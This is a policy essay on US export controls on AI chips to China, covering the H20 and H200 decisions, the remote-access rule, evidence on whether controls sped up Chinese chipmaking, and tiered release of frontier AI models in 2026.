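Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the new rule as a message to chip designers not to bother making special versions for China, because "the rules will catch up". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave Nvidia a similar warning that December. If a company redesigned a chip around the limit to give China AI capability, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

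Nvidia then designed another weakened chip, the H20. Its processing performance was 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower band began, and its density was about 2.9, under the other limit of 3.2. It had only about 15% of the H100's computing speed, so it was poorly suited to training large models.

Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more of it than the H100. Suppose a chip has to read all 70 billion one-byte parameters of a model to generate each token (a word or part of one). For a single user, the H100 could then generate at most about 48 tokens a second, and the H20 about 57. Some accounts say Nvidia also slowed the H20's links to other chips, but the widely reported speed is the same as the H100's.

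The H20 had about a fifth of the computing speed of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, but about a quarter more memory bandwidth. This comparison is based on Phillips-Robins and Tan, who say the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. That implies the 910C scores about 12,000 for processing and has a memory bandwidth of about 3.2 terabytes a second. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP told Lutnick that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, which was fair for memory bandwidth but not for computing speed.

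### A worldwide rule that never took effect

Chinese companies could also get American chips through other countries, by smuggling them or renting them in foreign data centres. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers, an approach similar to the 1995 limits on computers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy none. Most other countries, among them India, Israel and Switzerland, faced national caps equal to roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, although data-centre companies that met security requirements could get more.

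The rule also covered model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

American chip companies and several allies protested, and in May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. But the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says left companies unsure whether the parts that repeated older guidance still applied.

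### The H20 is banned, then allowed

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The H20 was strong in both, and the 2023 thresholds did not limit either. The government's stated reason was that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one.

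Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also applied to the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction, and wrote off $4.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use. The public record does not show who asked for the restriction. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, strongly supported it.

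In July the administration reversed the decision as part of its trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). Officials now defended the sales as a way to win customers and said little about supercomputers. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Huang had also been pressing for the sales.

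In remarks quoted by Quartz, Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to "the American technology stack". The stack includes the software that programmers use with Nvidia's chips. His argument is strongest on software, because programmers learn the same tools on a weak Nvidia chip as on a strong one.

His claim to be staying one step ahead of China is harder to defend. The H20 was a step ahead of Huawei's best chip in memory but well behind it in computing speed. Calling it Nvidia's "fourth best" leaves out which of these mattered to a particular buyer and how many chips China would get.

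In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and American export law forbids charging fees for licence applications. It also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales it had stopped four months earlier as dangerous.

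### The H200 and the 25% charge

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. Phillips-Robins (2025) writes in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Beijing had wanted such chips for years. He found it strange that Trump had secured a trade truce in October without offering the chips, then allowed them six weeks later without getting anything from China in return.

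Nvidia sells the same H200 to American customers, so the United States was now offering China an older chip instead of a weakened one. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the administration planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. That threshold would move as chips improved, like those of the 1990s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the detailed rule in January 2026. Officials would now judge applications case by case, rather than presume refusal, for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both fit under these limits. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

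An exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. The buyer cannot be military and must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States.

That last condition also helps the government collect its money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing. A proclamation issued on 14 January put a 25% duty on imports of such chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Applications to ship them directly to China from abroad still face a presumption of refusal. An import duty avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which probably explains why the administration did not repeat the 15%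 arrangement.

### Should the limit be on quality or quantity?

The 2022 and 2023 rules limited the quality of each chip but not the number that China could buy. The January 2026 rule also limited quantity, capping shipments to China at 50% of American shipments. The cap is measured in total processing performance and counts shipments since the chip first went on sale, so the allowance for a popular older chip is already large.

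Phillips-Robins, who advised Raimondo at the Commerce Department from 2023 to 2025, argued in his December article for the Carnegie Endowment that the number of chips sold mattered far more than the chip model. He put America's stock of AI computing power at more than ten times China's. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that without a limit on sales China would buy more than two million H200s in a year, cutting the American advantage to between 1.2 and 5 times. A couple of hundred thousand chips would help the companies that got them but leave most of the advantage in place.

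Four months later, he and Tan wrote in AI Frontiers that the 50% cap was too generous and could allow two million sales. The Institute for Progress estimated up to one million, which would still give Chinese AI companies about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply that year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has 10 units of computing power and China has 1. If 4 of the American units are H200s, the cap lets China buy 2 more units. China then has 3, and the American advantage falls from 10:1 to about 3:1. To keep the ratio at 10:1, the United States could let China add only one unit for every ten it adds itself.

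Phillips-Robins and Tan would combine the two kinds of limit. The United States would sell China only chips that match the best ones China can mass-produce, and would cap the total sold so that America keeps about 8 or 9 times as much computing power as China. Moolenaar's similar but stricter proposal would have stopped sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

Limits on chip quality are much easier to enforce than limits on quantity. An engineer can check a chip's speed, but nobody knows exactly how much computing power China has. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated 200,000 Huawei AI chips, while the research company SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Estimates of smuggling are just as uncertain. Chips also last for years, so a government that allows too many sales because of a bad estimate cannot correct the mistake by allowing fewer later.

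In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked companies about a third approach, which was to allow chips that could work together in groups of up to about 256 but not in the much larger groups needed to train the biggest models. This would have let ordinary businesses buy good chips without regulators having to count how many China had in total.

Quantity limits may give the seller more leverage. Phillips-Robins notes that each licence can specify a number of chips and an expiry date, and that officials can revoke it at any time. Washington had already used this approach in the Middle East. Trump promised large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, but the first approvals came six months later and covered only 35,000 chips. Lutnick had reportedly delayed the approvals until Emirati leaders followed through on promised investments.

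But a cap also leaves some customers without American chips, and they turn to Huawei. Limiting exported chips to the quality of Chinese ones has a similar weakness, because buyers then have little reason besides familiar software to choose Nvidia. Phillips-Robins and Tan accept losing some customers because they put America's lead in computing power first. If the main aim were to keep China dependent, both limits would have to be looser.

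### Nvidia stops shipping

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The American cap on these sales had little effect because Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while China withheld approval for large-scale imports. It also reported that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

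On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as head of Nvidia the week before, told investors that the company had stopped its licensed shipments to China after $2.4 billion of sales in the latest quarter, and had no current plans to resume them. She did not explain why. Beijing's limits are the obvious explanation, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

The day before, the government had released a rule on Chinese use of American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. A data centre, or a linked group of them, needs a licence if it provides Chinese companies with a total processing performance of more than 12 million. That equals about 760 H200s, a small number for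 a company training leading models.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, as well as American companies operating in those countries if the exporters file monthly reports. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

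The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, had called the H20 controls a negotiating chip in July 2025.

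Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 2027 to get a licence. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security first asked cloud companies how it might control this kind of access, in the same rule that banned the A800 and H800.

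## Did weakened AI chips slow China's own chipmaking or hasten it?

China had been funding replacements for foreign chips for eight years when the United States first restricted AI chip exports in 2022, so the weakened versions that followed did not start the effort. They probably kept Chinese developers on American software longer than a full ban would have. They had much less effect on how many good chips China could make, which depended mainly on its access to chipmaking machines. In 2025 the Chinese government also began rejecting the weakened chips.

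### The money came before the customers

In 2014 China announced more than $100 billion of subsidies for its chip industry. The next year its *Made in China 2025* plan aimed to replace imported chips with Chinese ones in key industries. In CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Gregory Allen describes a Chinese strategy of buying American AI chips for the time being while developing Chinese ones as soon as possible. China did much the same with Russian jet engines.

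Chinese state spending on chips doesn't seem to have closely followed individual American rules. The country's main chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The rounds came five years apart, each roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as the last. But the 2019 round followed the first American restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, so American pressure may have enlarged the later rounds.

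Chinese chipmakers had more trouble finding customers than money. *Made in China 2025* aimed for Chinese factories to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied only about 30%, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Officials had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but the results were disappointing because foreign chips were generally better. Even the armed forces preferred imports. Allen cites a Georgetown University review of 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, in which every purchase of AI chips specified American products.

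Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, had annual revenue of about 700 million yuan from 2021 to 2023, when Chinese companies could buy either Nvidia's full-strength chips or versions with slower links. In the first half of 2025 its revenue jumped to 2.9 billion yuan, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. By then Chinese buyers could legally get nothing better than Nvidia's H20, and for part of that period they could not get even that. China's AI industry was also growing very fast, so Cambricon would have sold more chips under any American policy, though probably not 40 times as many.

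### How much of the market has Nvidia lost?

Nvidia's Huang says his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The newest detailed figures come from a report by the research company IDC, which Reuters obtained in October 2026. The report puts Nvidia's share at 34% and Huawei's at 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The table adds shipment figures from 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) ("Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market falls to 34%, shipments down 44%"). Figures marked "about" are calculated from IDC's shares and growth rates.

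| Maker | Shipments in China, first half of 2025 | Shipments in China, first half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 1.2 million | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | More than 300,000 | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | Not given | About 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | Not given | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlun (Baidu) | Not given | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | Not given | About 60,000 | 3% |
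| All others | Not given | About 380,000 | 19% |

Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks also grew, so smaller companies must have made up part of the difference.

Other estimates of Chinese makers' current market share roughly agree, but forecasts vary widely. TrendForce, another research company, projected that their share would reach 50% in 2026. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that it had passed that level. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* covers a much higher forecast.

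These shares count chips, whose computing speeds differ greatly. If every Nvidia chip in IDC's 2026 figure were an H20 and every Huawei chip a 910C, Nvidia's shipments would provide about a quarter of the total computing speed of Huawei's. If Nvidia's were all H200s instead, they would provide more than one and a half times Huawei's total. IDC did not break down Nvidia's sales by product or say whether they included the B200 and B300, which American rules keep out of China.

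Huawei's output is just as uncertain. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but IDC counted more than 300,000 in the first half alone. The two figures may cover different models, and Huawei may have sold chips from stock. Not all of Huawei's chips were made in China. In 2024, Taiwan's TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a TSMC-made chip was found inside a Huawei AI processor.

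### Beijing turned the weakened chips away

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after the US government promised to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. But American proposals for tracking devices and kill switches had made the accusation believable.

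Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Smith and Burack (2025) report in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, that in September Beijing banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had weakened for China. Beijing left open the possibility of importing the B30A, a much stronger chip that Nvidia hoped to sell there.

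This was a sensible way for a buyer to limit its dependence. Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu 810E chips, which it says are comparable to the H20, so China gave up little by refusing that chip. Weakening the H20 had lowered the standard Chinese chipmakers had to meet. No Chinese company could match the B30A, however.

Beijing has also reserved parts of the market for Chinese products. According to the CSIS study of localisation, officials reportedly told telecoms operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, and in December that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their machines from Chinese suppliers. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing had published neither rule.

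The H200 got a more mixed reception. Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import Nvidia chips even when American rules allow the sale (劉, 2026, *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* ["First-half 2026 figures: Nvidia's China AI chip shipments fall 44%"]). Beijing approved only limited purchases, which gave the companies with the greatest need some good chips and left most of the market to Chinese makers.

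These controls fit Clayton and colleagues' model, in which a government that expects coercion blocks the foreign service so that a domestic one can grow. China stopped well short of the complete block in the model's simplest version, presumably because its own chips could not yet handle every task.

American policy may have made Beijing more determined, since Chinese leaders reportedly resented Lutnick's "addicted" remark. Better Chinese chips also made it easier to refuse the H20 in 2025 than it would have been in 2023. Both probably mattered, but the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

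### What developers choose when they are free to choose

Chinese AI companies have mostly wanted Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Smith and Burack attribute DeepSeek's trouble with training on Chinese chips to unstable hardware, slow links between chips and poor software. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips to run the finished model. This is consistent with Li's report that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models after Chinese makers had taken half the market.

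Some of Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, the software through which programmers control its chips. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades adding libraries of ready-made code to it. The main tools for building AI models, such as PyTorch, work with CUDA directly. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was built to work with Huawei's own tool, MindSpore. A company that moves to Huawei has to rewrite code, retrain engineers and test that its models still give the same results.

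The H20 tied programmers to Nvidia about as firmly as the H100 would have, because CUDA runs on both. This is the best evidence that weakened exports can preserve dependence. But the tie lasts only while companies can keep buying. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* warns that developers who switch may not want to return. If so, Washington could not undo the damage from its April 2025 ban on the H20 by lifting it three months later, because some companies had already begun moving their code.

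### Do sales take customers from Huawei?

ITIF, its affiliate the Center for Data Innovation, and Nvidia argue that American sales deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. After Trump approved the H200, ITIF published an article opposing the 25% fee because it would take money that American companies could spend on research. ITIF also wants tighter controls on jet engines, but its two positions are more consistent than they look, because China cannot yet make jet engines well and makes chips increasingly well.

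ITIF's evidence also weakens its case. It points out that China banned purchases of Nvidia chips in September 2025, a month after the H20 sales went ahead, and concludes that the American ban had been doing what Beijing wanted. But if Beijing stops companies from buying whenever imports threaten its chipmakers, an American decision to sell will not keep those customers. ITIF responds that Washington should press for access to the Chinese market in trade talks. Its *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026) repeats the general argument that American sales lock in Chinese users.

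Smith and Burack reply that China committed itself to self-sufficiency long ago and will drop Nvidia as soon as Huawei catches up. They argue that denying China Nvidia's chips would not drive buyers to Chinese suppliers in the meantime, because those suppliers cannot make enough. They put Nvidia's 2025 output at roughly 10 million AI-capable chips, compared with a highest estimate of about 1 million for Huawei. They also note that Nvidia was selling everything it could make, so each chip sent to China meant one fewer for American or allied customers.

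The most important question in this debate is probably whether Huawei had chips to spare. If Huawei sells everything it can make, an imported Nvidia chip doesn't take a sale from Huawei and mostly adds to China's computing power. This was roughly the case in early 2025, when Huawei shipped a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in China and buyers wanted more of both. As Huawei's output grows, each import is more likely to replace a Chinese chip, which strengthens the argument for selling but also gives Beijing more reason to block the sale.

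Weakened chips have probably held back Huawei's software more than its factories, which already have more orders than they can fill. The software improves when outside programmers find its faults, and programmers who stay with Nvidia's CUDA do not report bugs in CANN, Huawei's alternative.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes a case for selling China chips that depends less on China's home market. Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Brookings argues that if Huawei's AI chips become nearly as good as American ones, customers there will have a strong reason to buy whole systems from one company. It therefore advises Washington to sell China "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips, to weaken the incentive to build better ones.

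Brookings accepts that Huawei was already investing and argues only that scarcity would make it invest more. The three rounds of the Chinese chip fund suggest that state money would have kept growing without the restrictions. Private orders, such as Cambricon's, responded much more clearly to them. Following Brookings' advice would also give Chinese AI developers better chips immediately, while any delay to Huawei would take years to show.

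CSIS researchers disagree about the controls' effect. Allen wrote that there was "no realistic chance" of persuading China to give up its plan, so denial had little downside. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, who wrote the later CSIS study, agree that the plan predated the controls but conclude that the controls made private companies afraid to rely on foreign chips, which decades of Chinese policy had not done. Both views can be right, because the controls mattered more to companies that had been ignoring the government than to the government, which had already made up its mind.

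### A generator or a utility?

CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, concludes in *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) that selling chips would speed up Chinese AI without creating lasting dependence. It compares an AI chip to a generator, whose maker has no say over what it powers after the sale and whose owner can replace it or run it beside another make. An electricity company, by contrast, controls the supply every day.

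The comparison is accurate for chips that China already has, but less accurate for a company that needs more computing power every year. If a developer plans to double its stock of chips annually and the seller stops supplying it, the developer will have half the computing power it planned after one year and a quarter after two, even though all its chips still work. Losing a generator supplier for two years would hardly affect a factory whose demand for power stays the same.

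Selling chips gives the seller some leverage over the growth of the buyer's computing power. The faster the buyer can get chips elsewhere, the less leverage the seller has. Rented chips are much more like electricity, because the seller can cut off access to them.

CNAS also points to two leading American AI developers that reduced their reliance on Nvidia without any political pressure. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips and later moved most of its computing to chips designed by Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind moved to Google's own chips. CNAS reasons that Chinese companies under orders from their government can do the same.

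This shows that skilled engineers can leave CUDA. But Anthropic and Google moved to excellent chips that TSMC could make for them in large numbers, whereas DeepSeek tried to move to Huawei's chips and failed to train on them. CUDA may have been a smaller problem for DeepSeek than the chips themselves. A Chinese company that lacked only the software would probably follow Anthropic within a few years, but Chinese companies also need a chip worth moving to.

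### What the studies of export controls found

Nobody has measured how China's chip industry would have developed if Washington had allowed sales of full-strength chips, or banned sales entirely. Economists have studied earlier export controls, mostly by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones. All of those controls blocked goods or required licenses for them rather than weakening them, so the findings apply more directly to denying technology than to selling weakened versions.

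The most careful study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), finds that denying technology to China encouraged innovation there. It examined a 2007 American rule restricting exports of goods that the Chinese military might use. Officials drafted a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18. Using data from 2000 to 2013, the study compared Chinese companies that had imported goods in the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported only goods in the dropped ones.

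The affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from America fell by 89.5%, and they did not make up the loss with imports from other countries. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Related patents by Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods rose by 361%, but from a very low base, so the increase was about 0.07 patents a year for each supplier.

Some of these results are less certain than others. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not. They also had to identify suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule. Officials had dropped products from the list partly because China could buy them elsewhere, so the two groups of companies may have faced different pressures from the start.

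Studies of the Entity List, which restricts sales to named companies, disagree. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, matched listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones. It identified 182 listed companies in patent records and found that listing reduced total patents by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors. The most inventive companies had smaller declines.

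In contrast, Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that being put on the Entity List significantly raised patents and research spending among companies on the Chinese stock market from 2017 to 2022. The samples differ, since the World Bank study included earlier sanctions and companies not on the stock market. Chinese companies also have reasons to file patents that have little to do with making better products, such as qualifying for subsidies.

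Financial results are less ambiguous. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing cut revenue by 58%, assets by 36% and employment by 33%. Listing did not, on average, put companies out of business. The researchers, who work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, could not tell whether companies moved business to new affiliates that were not on the list. The fall in revenue also complicates the studies of innovation. If a company's revenue falls by 58% and its research spending stays the same, the share of revenue it spends on research rises to 2.4 times its previous level.

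Several of the studies find that suppliers to the restricted industries gained. Cao and colleagues report a modest rise in patents in fields that supply the sanctioned ones, and Han, Jiang and Mei found that such suppliers became more productive and did more original research. A restricted chip designer may shrink while the Chinese companies that sell it materials and tools improve. That helps China become more self-sufficient, though it may take years to produce a better chip.

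*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that American suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than expected when Washington put their Chinese customers on an export-control list. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value in total. Three years later, they had not replaced those customers with others at home or in friendly countries, while the listed Chinese companies had found new Chinese suppliers. But the American companies did not significantly cut their capital spending.

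ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model to argue that a complete break with the Chinese market would reduce chipmakers' revenue and therefore their research, though the result depends on the model's assumptions. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* replies that American companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more than their lost profits. Nvidia's record partly supports this view. It found other buyers for nearly everything it made, but not for the H20, which it could not sell elsewhere when Washington stopped sales to China. A company that designs a product for one restricted market depends on both that market and the decisions of two governments.

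### The machines that make the chips

A company like Huawei can design a good AI chip but be unable to produce many of them. Allen judged that before October 2022 the best Chinese designers were perhaps a year behind Nvidia, while Chinese makers of chipmaking machines were more than 15 years behind the best American ones. The October 2022 rule restricted advanced machines as well as chips. It also barred foreign factories that use American machines, including TSMC's, from making the restricted chips for Chinese customers. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls on machines in March 2023. Together with the United States, they account for nearly 90% of world sales of this equipment.

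Allen's account also contains the best reason for selling China weakened chips while denying it chipmaking equipment. Chinese chipmakers would still have to compete with American products below the performance threshold, and would have to rebuild almost the whole equipment industry before they could make their first chip above it. But this works only if Beijing lets the weakened chips compete, and since 2025 it has largely refused to.

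The equipment controls probably explain more of China's shortage of good chips than the weakened exports do. The later CSIS study says the controls effectively kept Chinese factories from moving beyond the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC had begun producing in 2018. In December 2024 Washington also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. Both restrictions apply however many H20s China buys, so a shortage of Huawei chips in 2025 is poor evidence that H20 sales had held Huawei back.

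The controls on machines had large gaps in the first years. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission study, compared monthly exports of restricted and unrestricted products from January 2017 to August 2024. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other countries rose by an average of 66.2%, and exports from the European Union rose by 139%. The extra sales were worth about $11.5 billion a year. Chinese factories were probably stocking up before their other suppliers' governments imposed controls too.

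China has also started to replace foreign chipmaking machines with its own. According to CSIS, Chinese suppliers' share of the home market rose from 10–15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Most of the growth is probably in machines for older types of chip. The hardest machine to replace prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells it. By December 2025, a laboratory in Shenzhen had reportedly built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers, but the machine had not yet made working chips.

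Refusing to sell China chipmaking machines has pushed it to develop substitutes, as restrictions on chips did. Substitution has gone further in chips, where Chinese makers now have around half the market. But a chip that matches the H20 is much easier to make than ASML's best machine, so this difference doesn't show that selling a weakened product hastens a replacement more than refusing to sell.

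### Chips that the figures miss

Smuggled chips make China look less dependent on American technology than it is. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on preventing chip trafficking, cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips. That is few beside Nvidia's legal sales, but if they were H100s, together they could compute as fast as about 220,000 H20s.

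American prosecutors usually discover these shipments long afterwards. In October 2026 they arrested the owner of a Californian server business on charges of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The charges have not yet been tested in court. Nobody knows how many such shipments IDC's count of Nvidia chips includes.

No estimate of the Chinese market includes the American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A developer that trains its models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and runs them on Huawei chips at home appears in IDC's figures only as a Huawei customer. Nvidia's 34% share therefore probably understates how much Chinese AI development still relies on American chips, particularly for training. Chinese developers are also more exposed to a cut-off than that share suggests, because Washington can cut off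 access to rented chips more easily than to chips in Chinese data centres. The November 2026 rule on remote access was its first serious attempt to restrict rented chips.

Better tracking would help curb smuggling, and *5G CATS* proposes authorising chips through mobile networks. But a chip that needs permission to work would strengthen the complaint Beijing made about the H20 in 2025.

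## Does offering frontier AI models in tiers keep other countries dependent?

Most people use leading American AI models over the internet and never receive a copy. The developer runs these hosted models on computers it controls, so it can easily offer tiered access by giving different users different versions of the same model, and it can change or withdraw any version later. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered models this way in 2026. In June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models, even from customers in allied countries.

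Tiers have probably created little dependence so far. Most customers can change AI suppliers more easily than an airline can change engines, and Chinese developers give away models that come close to the best American ones. The June withdrawal gave other governments a new reason to want alternatives, but most of their programmes to build them began earlier.

The American rules are hard to judge because the government has not published them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unclear, including which models the rules cover, who may read the rules, and whether they stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

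### Full, safeguarded and withheld models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and reports that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

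On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Business Today (2026) reported that India was among the countries, and 9to5Mac (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Samsung and NATO had joined.

A week later Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request to Fable 5. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

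IBM charged less for its slow printer than for its fast one, but Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reaching customers who could pay less was therefore not Anthropic's reason for weakening the model. American customers also got the weakened version, as they had with GPS.

The weakening hardly affects most work. Anthropic's newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The safeguards therefore give a foreign bank or law firm little reason to look for a substitute, just as the speed and altitude limits on GPS receivers never hindered surveyors. A foreign security company has much more reason, because the safeguards block hacking.

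OpenAI has mostly staggered its releases. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including its partners abroad, and should not become the default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20. The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

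| 2026 | Model | Who got the strongest version | What other customers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, and about 200 after the June expansion | Anthropic's weaker public models |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Glasswing partners | Fable 5, the same model with safeguards |
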